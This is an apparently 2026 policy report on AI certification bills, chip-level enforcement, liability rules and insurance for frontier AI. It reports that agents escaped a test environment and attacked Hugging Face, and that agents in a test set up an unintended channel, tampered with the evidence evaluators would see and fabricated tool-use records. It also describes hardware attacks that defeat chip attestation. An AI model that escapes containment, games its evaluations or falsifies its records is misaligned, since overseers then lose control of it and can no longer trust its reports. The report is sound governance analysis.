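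Of the three states, only Illinois requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Auditors there must be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but Bullock notes that the law gives no agency explicit power to define those standards. The field is so new that few accepted standards exist.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department write detailed rules. It would require more of larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to publish a report on it by the time of release. A "large" developer, with at least 1 billion dollars of AI spending and more than 50 million in revenue over three years, would also need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. A "very large" developer, with at least 10 billion in spending and more than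 5 billion in revenue, would have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

| What a ban must define | What the FRONTIER Act provides |
|---|---|
| Systems | General-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Property | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Certifier | Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, which assess the company and do not approve models |
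| Burden of proof | On the government, if it wants to stop a model |
| Changes | A significant change in how a model is deployed requires a new report |
| Penalty | Up to 1 million dollars a day for most violations, and 10 million for defying an emergency order |

The property the bill requires is far from anything a proof could establish. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or other crimes, or a model that escapes control. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. On a simple reading, a model that would bring benefits worth $50 billion but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is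 $10 billion.

A verifier could still use proofs as evidence, since each organisation proposes its own methods when it applies for a licence. If a verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate. But the bill does not expressly penalise a developer whose response is inadequate. Bullock criticised an earlier draft for the same gap.

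The bill's registration clause comes closest to a ban, because a large developer could not legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials could not reject it on the grounds that a model was unsafe. The specific fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which would matter little to a company of this size. An injunction, which the bill also allows, would matter much more. Congress could turn this clause into a certification law by adding a certificate to the required documents.

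Two other clauses would make a certification law harder to introduce. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. It would explicitly bar states from requiring certification or other approval before developers train or release a model, so a state could not demand proof certificates for these models. A state could still regulate businesses that use AI, so it might be able to require a hospital to put a certified gate around a chatbot.

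### Where the federal bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated the bill. It is numbered H.R. 9925 and had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It replaced a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws for only three years. The July text has no such limit. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the restrictions on states and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

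In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Such rules would suit proofs better than the rest of the bill does, since engineers can state precisely which computers a model must not reach. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

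### Stopping a particular model by order

The federal government has already taken one model off the market without a certification law. According to Bullock, on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, because of concerns about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. By November, Anthropic was offering a later version, Claude Fable 5.2.

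Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any authority to require licences for AI models. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, as Depp describes in *Certified Uncertain*.

Bullock calls the use of export controls a de facto licensing regime, but under a licensing law a company would normally know what it has to show and how it can appeal. Export controls were not designed for this purpose, and Anthropic had no such process.

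The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

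This would also be the only way the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one against Fable 5 would then be unenforceable if it rested substantially on that ground.

Under this system a model is legal until the government issues an emergency order against it, whereas a ban on uncertified AI would require the developer to get it certified first. Emergency orders avoid holding back safe models, but they depend on officials noticing the danger in time. The bill helps a little by requiring a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, though an escaped model could do a lot of harm in that time.

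### Whether developers would choose their own referees

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must pay for oversight by private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has argued for a similar system and compares it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil (AI Frontiers, July 2026), summarises their argument that governments understand AI less well than its developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. On this argument, private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their standards.

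States have begun to try AI certification. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that creates a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court. Virginia has only ordered a study. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, failed.

Under these plans, developers would usually choose and pay their own verifier. Weil compares this to how credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks could take their securities to whichever agency would rate them highest, so agencies had a reason to be lenient. An AI verifier that wants repeat business would also have a reason to be lenient.

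Supporters point to Underwriters Laboratories, which people trust even though manufacturers pay it to test their electrical products. Weil answers that the buyer of a toaster is usually the person it might injure, so buyers want honest tests. A rogue AI model could attack a company that had never dealt with its developer, so the developer's customers would have much less reason to care whether the tests were honest. Fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down, also backed the laboratory in its early decades.

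The FRONTIER Act contains several safeguards against lenient verifiers. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and send their reports to the government at the same time as to the developer. They would lose their licences if models they had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The government could also order another assessment to check a verifier's result. However, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe, even for carelessness. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

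The government would need some very good experts to reliably spot bad assessments. Weil goes too far in objecting that these officials would have the expertise to do the assessments themselves, because checking a sample of assessments takes fewer experts than doing all of them. Bullock thinks the government should start building this expertise immediately, but doubts that the current Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would make it a priority. Bullock also thinks federal rules could prevent the race towards lenient audits that is likely in Illinois.

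Proof certificates would remove part of the conflict of interest, because a proof checker returns the same result no matter who pays for it. A developer could still seek out a verifier willing to accept a weak specification or a convenient assumption. The government could prevent this by writing the specifications itself, or by publishing every specification a verifier accepts so that outsiders can look for flaws in it. Weil would rather give the job to insurers, who would have their own money at risk.

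### Whether anyone can license a changing system

Depp, writing for the Committee for Justice, an American legal advocacy group, argues that no finite set of tests can show how an AI system will behave with every user, tool and update. Depp concludes that the government should use tests to find problems but not require systems to pass them before release.

A good test result means much less if agents can tamper with the record of the test. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate that the designers had not intended, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of them worked on changing the evidence that evaluators would see. Outside investigators found fabricated records of tool use in parts of about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

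Depp also objects to licensing on economic grounds. A licensing office could stop different companies from trying different designs in real use, which is the only way to learn much of what people need to know about safety. Licences would also protect the companies that already dominate the market, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance across billions of dollars in sales and a start-up cannot. Customers might also mistake a licence for a government guarantee.

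Supporters of licensing can reply that other dangerous products already bear this burden. Companies may not sell a new drug without approval, even though no finite trial can show that it is safe for every patient. Airlines likewise need certified aircraft, although nobody can test the software for a billion hours. Regulators in both industries accept incomplete evidence, attach conditions to approval and keep monitoring the product afterwards. Depp agrees that drug approval manages uncertainty without removing it, but considers the system too slow and centralised to copy for AI.

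The impossibility of a complete test is therefore a weak argument against licensing in general, though a good one against a permanent licence based on a single round of tests. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a pill has the same ingredients after approval, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks and customers may connect it to tools that no regulator has seen. A licence for AI would have to expire or require review when the model or its permissions changed.

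Licensing a verified gate instead of the model would avoid much of the problem that systems change, because the gate's proof holds whatever the model requests. The economic objection would remain, because start-ups would find it harder than large companies to afford the computing power that long proofs need. Exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does for its strictest duties, would reduce that problem, but it would also exempt a small developer that built something dangerous.

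### How a chip could refuse an uncertified program

A law works only on people who obey it or fear getting caught. Tegmark and Omohundro instead want chips that check a proof before running a program. A simpler design would leave the proof to a regulator and have the chip check only a digital signature, as phones and game consoles do with their software. For an AI model it could work like this:

1. The developer sends the regulator the program, the model's weights and the proof. If a proof checker accepts the proof, the regulator calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered even one weight. The regulator signs the hash with a secret key.
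2. The chip contains a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. Before running the program, the chip calculates the hash again and checks the signature.
3. If the check fails, the chip refuses to load the program.
4. If sensors detect that someone is drilling into the chip or disturbing its power supply, the chip erases the secret keys it needs in order to work.

A signature shows only that the holder of the secret key approved the program. If someone steals the key or bribes an official, the chip will run a dangerous model. A chip that checked the proof itself would avoid this weakness, but it would need a built-in proof checker. The bugs found in Lean's checker in 2026 show that the chip maker would have to be able to update the checker. The chip would then need a signature to tell a real update from a false one, so somebody would still hold a powerful key.

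Applying this to AI is harder than to a games console. An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and the same short program can do this for a certified model and an uncertified one. The signature therefore has to cover the weights as well. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a system that could read 10 gigabytes a second would need 14 seconds to calculate the hash, which is a small delay at startup. But large models run on many chips, and each chip would have to check that its part of the model belonged to a certified whole.

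Training is a bigger problem, because it changes the weights at every step, so nobody can sign them in advance. The regulator could sign the training program instead, after checking a proof that the program cannot send anything outside the data centre. It could also limit how many chips may work together without a signature. That limit would make the largest unsigned training runs difficult but leave researchers free to do small experiments.

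In February 2021 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, released a graphics card designed to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run at about half speed when it did. The next month the company accidentally published software that removed the limit. By May 2022, miners could get full speed from later cards with a similar limit. Nvidia was trying to recognise one forbidden program among all the permitted ones, which is harder than allowing only signed programs. But people had a financial motive to defeat the limit and did so within about a year, and the motive to run a powerful uncertified AI could be far stronger.

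### What AI chips can check in 2026

Several existing features resemble parts of this scheme, but they answer different questions.

| Check | What it establishes | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | The chip maker approved the chip's own control software | Standard on Nvidia's data-centre chips |
| Attestation | A genuine chip is running a particular version of that software | Available on recent Nvidia chips |
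| Location | The chip is within a certain distance of a known computer | Optional software from Nvidia |
| Signed models | A regulator approved the model | No AI chip appears to require this |
| Safety proofs | The program meets a specification | No AI chip appears to do this |

Governments want location checks mainly to catch smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, called for such checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install.

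One method of checking a chip's location sends the chip a random number and measures how long it takes to return the number with a signature. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A slow connection can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

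A location check doesn't show what a chip is running, so a chip in an approved data centre could pass while running an untested model. Attestation comes closer because it lets the owner prove to someone else which software is in use, but it only produces a report, and the other person must decide what to do about it. To enforce a ban, the chip would have to block uncertified models even when its owner wanted to run them.

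Most of these security features protect the chip's user from outsiders, but enforcing a ban would require features that hold up against the user, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as needed. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to spy on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove what software they are running, then used those keys to undermine Nvidia's protected mode. Chip makers generally say that these features are not meant to stop such physical attacks. Banks use small security devices that erase their keys when someone opens them, but nobody has shown that this would work reliably for large AI chips, which need constant cooling and repair.

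### Existing chips, open models and other countries

Adding these checks to new chips would not affect the chips people already own. If every new chip required a signature and the world's total AI computing power doubled each year, the old chips would provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three, but they could still do as much work as before.

Chips already in use could train a dangerous model, if $10^{26}$ operations is the right threshold. One chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 from 2022 achieves in training, would take about 8,000 years to reach that threshold, but 25,000 of them would take about 116 days. Regulators would therefore have to register or buy back the largest groups of old chips, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

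Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes if each weight is stored in four bits, which fits in the memory of two high-end gaming cards. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. A law could require a certificate before publication, but once people had copies, no regulator could recall them all.

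The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a significant change that can require a new risk report. An emergency order would also apply to modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not cover someone who had downloaded the weights earlier and was working alone.

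Other countries could also make the chips or the models. An American rule could reach many foreign buyers, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. But Chinese companies make their own AI chips and publish capable open-weight models, and foreign customers would have a reason to prefer chips that no American regulator could block. A ban in one country could still cover companies that sell AI services there, much as the European Union requires imported machinery to meet its rules. To stop someone from training a dangerous model elsewhere, governments would have to agree on a common rule. In 2026, the managers of Britain's Safeguarded AI programme came to see such an agreement as less likely.

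## How a certificate would change liability

Even if running an uncertified AI system is legal, its developer can still have to pay for the harm it causes. How much a proof certificate would help the developer in court depends on what the injured person has to show. In a negligence case, that person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In a product-defect case, they must show that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. Under full strict liability, which American courts apply to activities such as blasting, they must show only that the activity caused the harm.

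Suppose the obstacle the car hit on the wet road was a parked van with someone inside. The car's proof was correct, but it assumed the car could brake at 5 m/s², which was too high for a wet road.

| Legal test | What the injured person must show | What the certificate would do |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The manufacturer was careless, and this caused the injury | Help to show care over the software, but not over the brakes |
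| Product defect | The car was less safe than people may expect, and this caused the injury | Very little, since people expect a car to stop in the rain |
| Full strict liability | The car caused the injury | Nothing |

The certificate could even damage the manufacturer's defence. It puts the figure of 5 m/s² in writing, and the injured person's lawyer would ask whether anyone had tested the brakes in the rain.

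### When skipping a proof becomes careless

Developers cannot escape a negligence claim just by showing that their competitors take the same risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites an American case from 1932 about a tugboat that lost its cargo. The boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

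Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that decision, later expressed the reasoning as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < (P_0 - P_1)L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $L$ is the loss if an accident happens, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the chances of an accident without the precaution and with it.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a proof about the software around it would cut that chance to 0.2%. The proof would prevent $8 million of expected damage. A developer could reasonably skip it at a price of $20 million but not at $3 million. As AI makes proofs cheaper, skipping one could become negligent without any change in the law, even if no other company writes such proofs. This applies only where a proof is feasible. A court could fault a company for not verifying a payment gate, but would be unlikely to fault it for lacking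 a proof about a chatbot if nobody knows how to write such a proof.

If a statute required a certificate, not having one could establish fault, because American law can treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself. The injured person would still have to show that the missing certificate was connected to the injury. Voluntary standards carry less weight, although Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts could already use the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the standards agency NIST, to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. Meeting a standard is usually only evidence of reasonable care, because a court can decide that a careful developer would have done more.

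### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under the old rules, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a business.

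The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. But according to Chambers' *Defective by Design*, courts must presume a defect in three situations: the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the product does not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctions in normal use. The manufacturer can then try to show that the product was not defective.

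No EU law requires a proof certificate, so the lack of one does not create a presumption that a product is defective. If a future law required one for the software that limits a robot's speed, for example, an injured worker could probably rely on its absence instead of having to find the bug. The manufacturer would then have to show that the software was safe despite the missing certificate.

Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes. Neural networks are an obvious candidate for this presumption. A proof about a runtime gate could help a manufacturer answer such a claim, but only if the gate was meant to block that kind of harm.

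Certificates might matter most in disclosure. A court can order a manufacturer to hand over evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in an understandable form. A judge couldn't use 6.5 million lines of Lean, but could easily follow a page listing the assumptions and the evidence for each. The manufacturer might also have to disclose its failed proof attempts. For example, the engineers who accepted aircraft networks that violated one property probably made a sensible decision, but it would look bad after a crash. Some companies might prefer not to look for violations, but this could also count against them under negligence law.

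Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Better verification tools make this defence harder to use, because a manufacturer can hardly call a bug undiscoverable if an available verifier would have found it, even if the company never ran the verifier. A certificate would help most with a weakness nobody knew about, such as memory chips' vulnerability to Rowhammer before researchers discovered it. States may also drop the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

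Januschewsky notes that a manufacturer that still controls its software after the sale can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to provide a security update. A certificate for the original version would be little help if an update caused the harm.

The Directive does not cover some of the harm that proofs are best at preventing. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. The family that hired an AI travel agent could not use the Directive to recover 2,000 euros of overspending, and would have to rely on its contract. The contract may not help much, since ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

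The Directive also leaves a gap for harm during development, because it covers products on the market. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on an unreleased model. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

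Each EU state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. In August, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 states had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Slovakia and the Netherlands were well advanced, but five states had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four. Januschewsky reports that Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. A directive generally creates no duties between private parties until a state adopts it, so someone injured by faulty software in a late state may have to rely on the old rules.

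### Two opposite American proposals

No U.S. federal law settles who pays for a catastrophe involving AI. Two proposals from 2026 would give opposite answers: the Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*.

| | Future of Life Institute's model bill | Illinois SB 3444 |
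|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose, trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and able to cause a catastrophe | Trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or at a computing cost above $100 million |
| Harm | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, through certain weapons or unsupervised criminal conduct |
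| When the developer pays | Whenever its model causes the harm | Only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or failed to meet the bill's conditions |
| Effect of a proof certificate | No defence | None required |

The Future of Life Institute argues that building the most powerful AI is as hazardous as blasting or storing explosives and should fall under the same liability rule. It also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Under this bill, a certificate would not protect a developer in court, but a good proof would still save it money by making a catastrophe less likely.

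A developer could qualify for protection under SB 3444 by publishing a safety protocol, following it before release, and publishing a report on its tests. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of the testing, and the developer may remove trade secrets. Nobody outside the company has to check that the tests are adequate. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

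OpenAI said it supported the bill because it would reduce the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). It also warned against a patchwork of state rules. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that courts don't usually require intent or recklessness when a company does something highly dangerous.

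The bill would have protected developers only against claims for the largest disasters, so a careless developer might have had to pay for an accident that killed 50 people but not for one that killed 500.

The Illinois Senate extended the deadline for SB 3444 three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the law that requires yearly audits. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

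### How a safe harbour could reward the wrong proof

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. SB 3444 offered one in return for documents. A legislature could offer one in return for a proof certificate. A certificate would be much harder to get than the documents, but the protection would give developers a strong reason to write proofs.

Whether developers would write useful proofs depends on the details. Suppose again that an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, this time by escaping and attacking other companies. For $3 million, the developer can prove that the agent's software reaches only approved computers, which cuts the chance to 0.2%. For $1 million, it can prove that the agent never exceeds its budget, which leaves the chance at 1%. The table gives the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, including the proof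 and any damages.

| Rule | No proof | Proof about connections | Proof about the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Any certificate removes all liability | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Any certificate caps liability at $200 million | 10 | 3.4 | 3 |
| A certificate removes liability only for the kind of harm it addresses | 10 | 3 | 11 |

Under strict liability, the developer already has good reason to choose the useful proof. If any certificate removed all liability, the developer would save the most money by proving the wrong property. A proof checker would accept this cheaper proof because it would be correct, but victims of an escape would get no compensation.

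A cap on liability reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kierans and colleagues recommend linking certification to liability caps modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits how much the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident. They suggest a cap could persuade AI companies to accept strict safety standards voluntarily, but acknowledge that it does not limit the harm itself. In the example, victims would recover at most a fifth of their losses under a $200 million cap.

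The last rule in the table works best, but legislators would have to decide what happens when an assumption is false. Protection that applied only if every assumption was true would be worthless to the developer, because the harm cannot happen if the assumptions are true and the proof is correct. If legislators protected the developer even when an assumption was false, it would have little reason to check its assumptions.

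A reasonable compromise is to protect developers who had good evidence for each assumption. A court would still have to judge whether the developer was careless, as in an ordinary negligence case, but on far fewer questions. For the car, it could examine the brakes and sensors and skip the control software. The court should also decide for itself whether the proved property was the right one. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, defines when a self-driving car is to blame for a crash, but a manufacturer should not be able to choose the definition a court uses to judge its cars.

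### When nobody can trace the system

Liability deters a company only if victims can identify it. Omohundro argues that victims of powerful AI often won't be able to. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times. Someone could use a modified copy to launch a cyberattack anonymously or to frame somebody else.

Omohundro's partial remedy is a provenance record, which would list who created a model and who has changed it. Cloud companies could record a hash of each model they run, and makers of drones and robots could refuse to let a model without a record control their machines. Courts could then trace harm from any recorded model. People could still run unrecorded models on their own computers, so Omohundro would rather block harmful actions in advance with provable contracts.

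The Future of Life Institute's bill deals with part of the problem. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving that model or modified versions of it. Victims would not have to find the person who modified the model, but they would still have to show which published model the modified version came from. The rule would make developers much less willing to publish weights, which supporters of open models would consider a serious drawback.

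Those who favour liability reply that it leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know their own systems best. In the example above, suppose $3 million of extra testing and isolation would cut the chance of an escape to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost would be $4 million with these precautions and $5 million with the proof, so it would choose the testing and isolation. A law that required the proof would make the developer spend the money on the less effective precaution. Liability can also adapt as methods improve, without anyone amending a statute.

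This argument is good for large, identifiable companies that can afford the damages, but much weaker for anonymous attackers and for judgment-proof companies, which could never pay for a catastrophe. Harm from a large company's model is at least sometimes traceable, as it was when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Omohundro's objection therefore supports adding preventive controls where harm can't be traced, without giving up liability where it can.

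### Who answers for a false assumption

In most cases the injured person could claim against the developer or manufacturer, since it chose to sell the product. Under the EU Directive, the carmaker would probably have to pay for the crash on the wet road even if a certifier had approved its figure for the brakes. The Future of Life Institute's bill would also put liability on developers alone and make all the developers behind a model responsible for the whole loss.

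The certifier's liability depends on what it promised to check. If it confirmed only that the proof was valid, it did its job. If it also vouched for the brakes without seeing any tests, the victim might have a negligence claim against it. In a medical-device precedent from 2021, a French appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had been negligent in certifying a manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The FRONTIER Act would rule out nearly all such claims against licensed AI verifiers in the United States, which would weaken their incentive to question a developer's assumptions.

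Toolmakers would rarely be liable. If a bug in a proof checker let a false proof through, the AI developer would still be liable for the product. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts companies that provide tools, and the EU Directive would probably exempt a free proof checker supplied non-commercially. This seems fair to volunteers who give their software away, but it leaves AI developers with the risk of relying on a single checker.

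An operator may be responsible if it ignores the conditions on the certificate, for example by using a car in city traffic when the certificate covers only a fenced test track. Under another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502*, a company that uses an AI system would be liable as if it were the developer if it changed the system substantially, or if it deliberately misused the system against the terms of an express warranty and this caused the injury. The EU Directive likewise treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market as its manufacturer. But a carmaker could not escape liability by writing "dry roads only" in the manual, because it can easily foresee that people will drive in the rain.

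Kierans and colleagues think AI developers should also be liable for some misuse by outsiders, just as nuclear operators are liable for harm that third parties cause when the operator's security was inadequate. A developer whose proof assumed that nobody could steal the model's weights would then be liable for harm from a theft that better security would have prevented.

Companies can agree by contract who will reimburse whom. A contract could make the brake supplier responsible for the figure of 5 m/s² and the certifier responsible for checking it, so that the carmaker could recover from them what it paid the victim. The Future of Life Institute's bill would limit such agreements by voiding any contract that forces another company to cover a frontier developer's liability. The institute argues that large developers use these contracts to push the risk onto small companies, which have little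 ability to test or fix the model.

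## How insurers come to set safety conditions

Liability insurance weakens a developer's reason to prevent accidents, an effect called moral hazard, but gives the insurer a reason to prevent them. The insurer can make its cover depend on how carefully the developer works, though this does not always offset the moral hazard. Trout cites a study of traffic deaths that found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers took out car insurance.

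### How an insurer can enforce safety

An insurer can inspect a customer before covering it, and keep inspecting afterwards. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers for this, and the rating they give a plant affects its premium. An insurer can also set conditions. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which adds a second check at login, such as a code from a phone. Car insurers monitor some customers with devices that record how they drive. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount became 30% safer.

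An insurer can make the customer pay the first part of any loss, refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms, or refuse to insure the customer at all.

Insurers sometimes shape safety rules that apply to everyone. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write safety codes. According to CSIS, state and local governments almost always turn such codes into law, because insurers grade each community on how strictly it enforces them and set prices accordingly. A company that insures most of the houses in a street has more reason to pay for fire prevention than any single owner, because preventing a fire in one house also protects the other houses it insures nearby.

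For AI, an insurer could require a proof certificate for the gate around a payment agent, run the proof checker on each new version, and suspend cover if the certificate lapsed.

### Who makes a company buy insurance

A refusal costs nothing to a company that can do without insurance. Insurers therefore have power mainly where someone else requires cover.

The law often requires people to buy insurance. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Lenders can require cover too, as Trout (2026) describes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects stopped because bank loans often required that cover. Business customers also routinely refuse suppliers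 who cannot show that they are insured, according to CSIS.

Lenders and customers mostly want protection from their own losses. They have little reason to demand insurance against harm to strangers, such as the companies that an escaped AI agent might attack, so the law would probably have to require it.

The law would also have to make developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on AI that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that will never owe damages has no liability to insure, so a bill like Illinois's SB 3444 would have removed much of the reason to buy cover for the largest disasters.

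### A company that could never pay

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. It could halve that chance by spending $50 million a year, which would be well worth the cost to society because it would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. But the company can lose no more than the $1 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss would fall only from $10 million to $5 million a year, and it would not spend the $50 million.

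Now suppose the law requires insurance for the full $20 billion, and the insurer charges a fair premium, equal to the expected loss. The premium is $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the company spends $50 million to save $100 million. The table gives the company's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars, including the premium, the precaution and any loss it bears itself.

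| Insurance | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 55 | Skip it |
| Full cover, and the insurer can verify the precaution | 200 | 150 | Buy it |
| Full cover, but the insurer cannot verify the precaution | 200 | 250 | Skip it |
| $2 billion of cover, and the insurer can verify the precaution | 30 | 65 | Skip it |

If an insurer cannot tell whether a company has taken a precaution, it charges the same premium either way, and the company saves nothing on insurance by taking it. A precaution is therefore worth more to the company if the insurer can verify it cheaply. This is probably the best commercial argument for proof certificates.

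Limited cover creates a weaker incentive to take the precaution. With $2 billion of cover, the company and its insurer could lose only $3 billion between them, and victims would bear the other $17 billion. Cover would have to reach $9 billion before the precaution paid for itself.

Compulsory cover could also put the company out of business. Even with the precaution, it would pay $150 million a year, which might be more than it earns. Closing it could be right if its products were worth less than the harm they risked. But real premiums also include the insurer's costs and profit, so compulsory cover would close some companies that were worth keeping.

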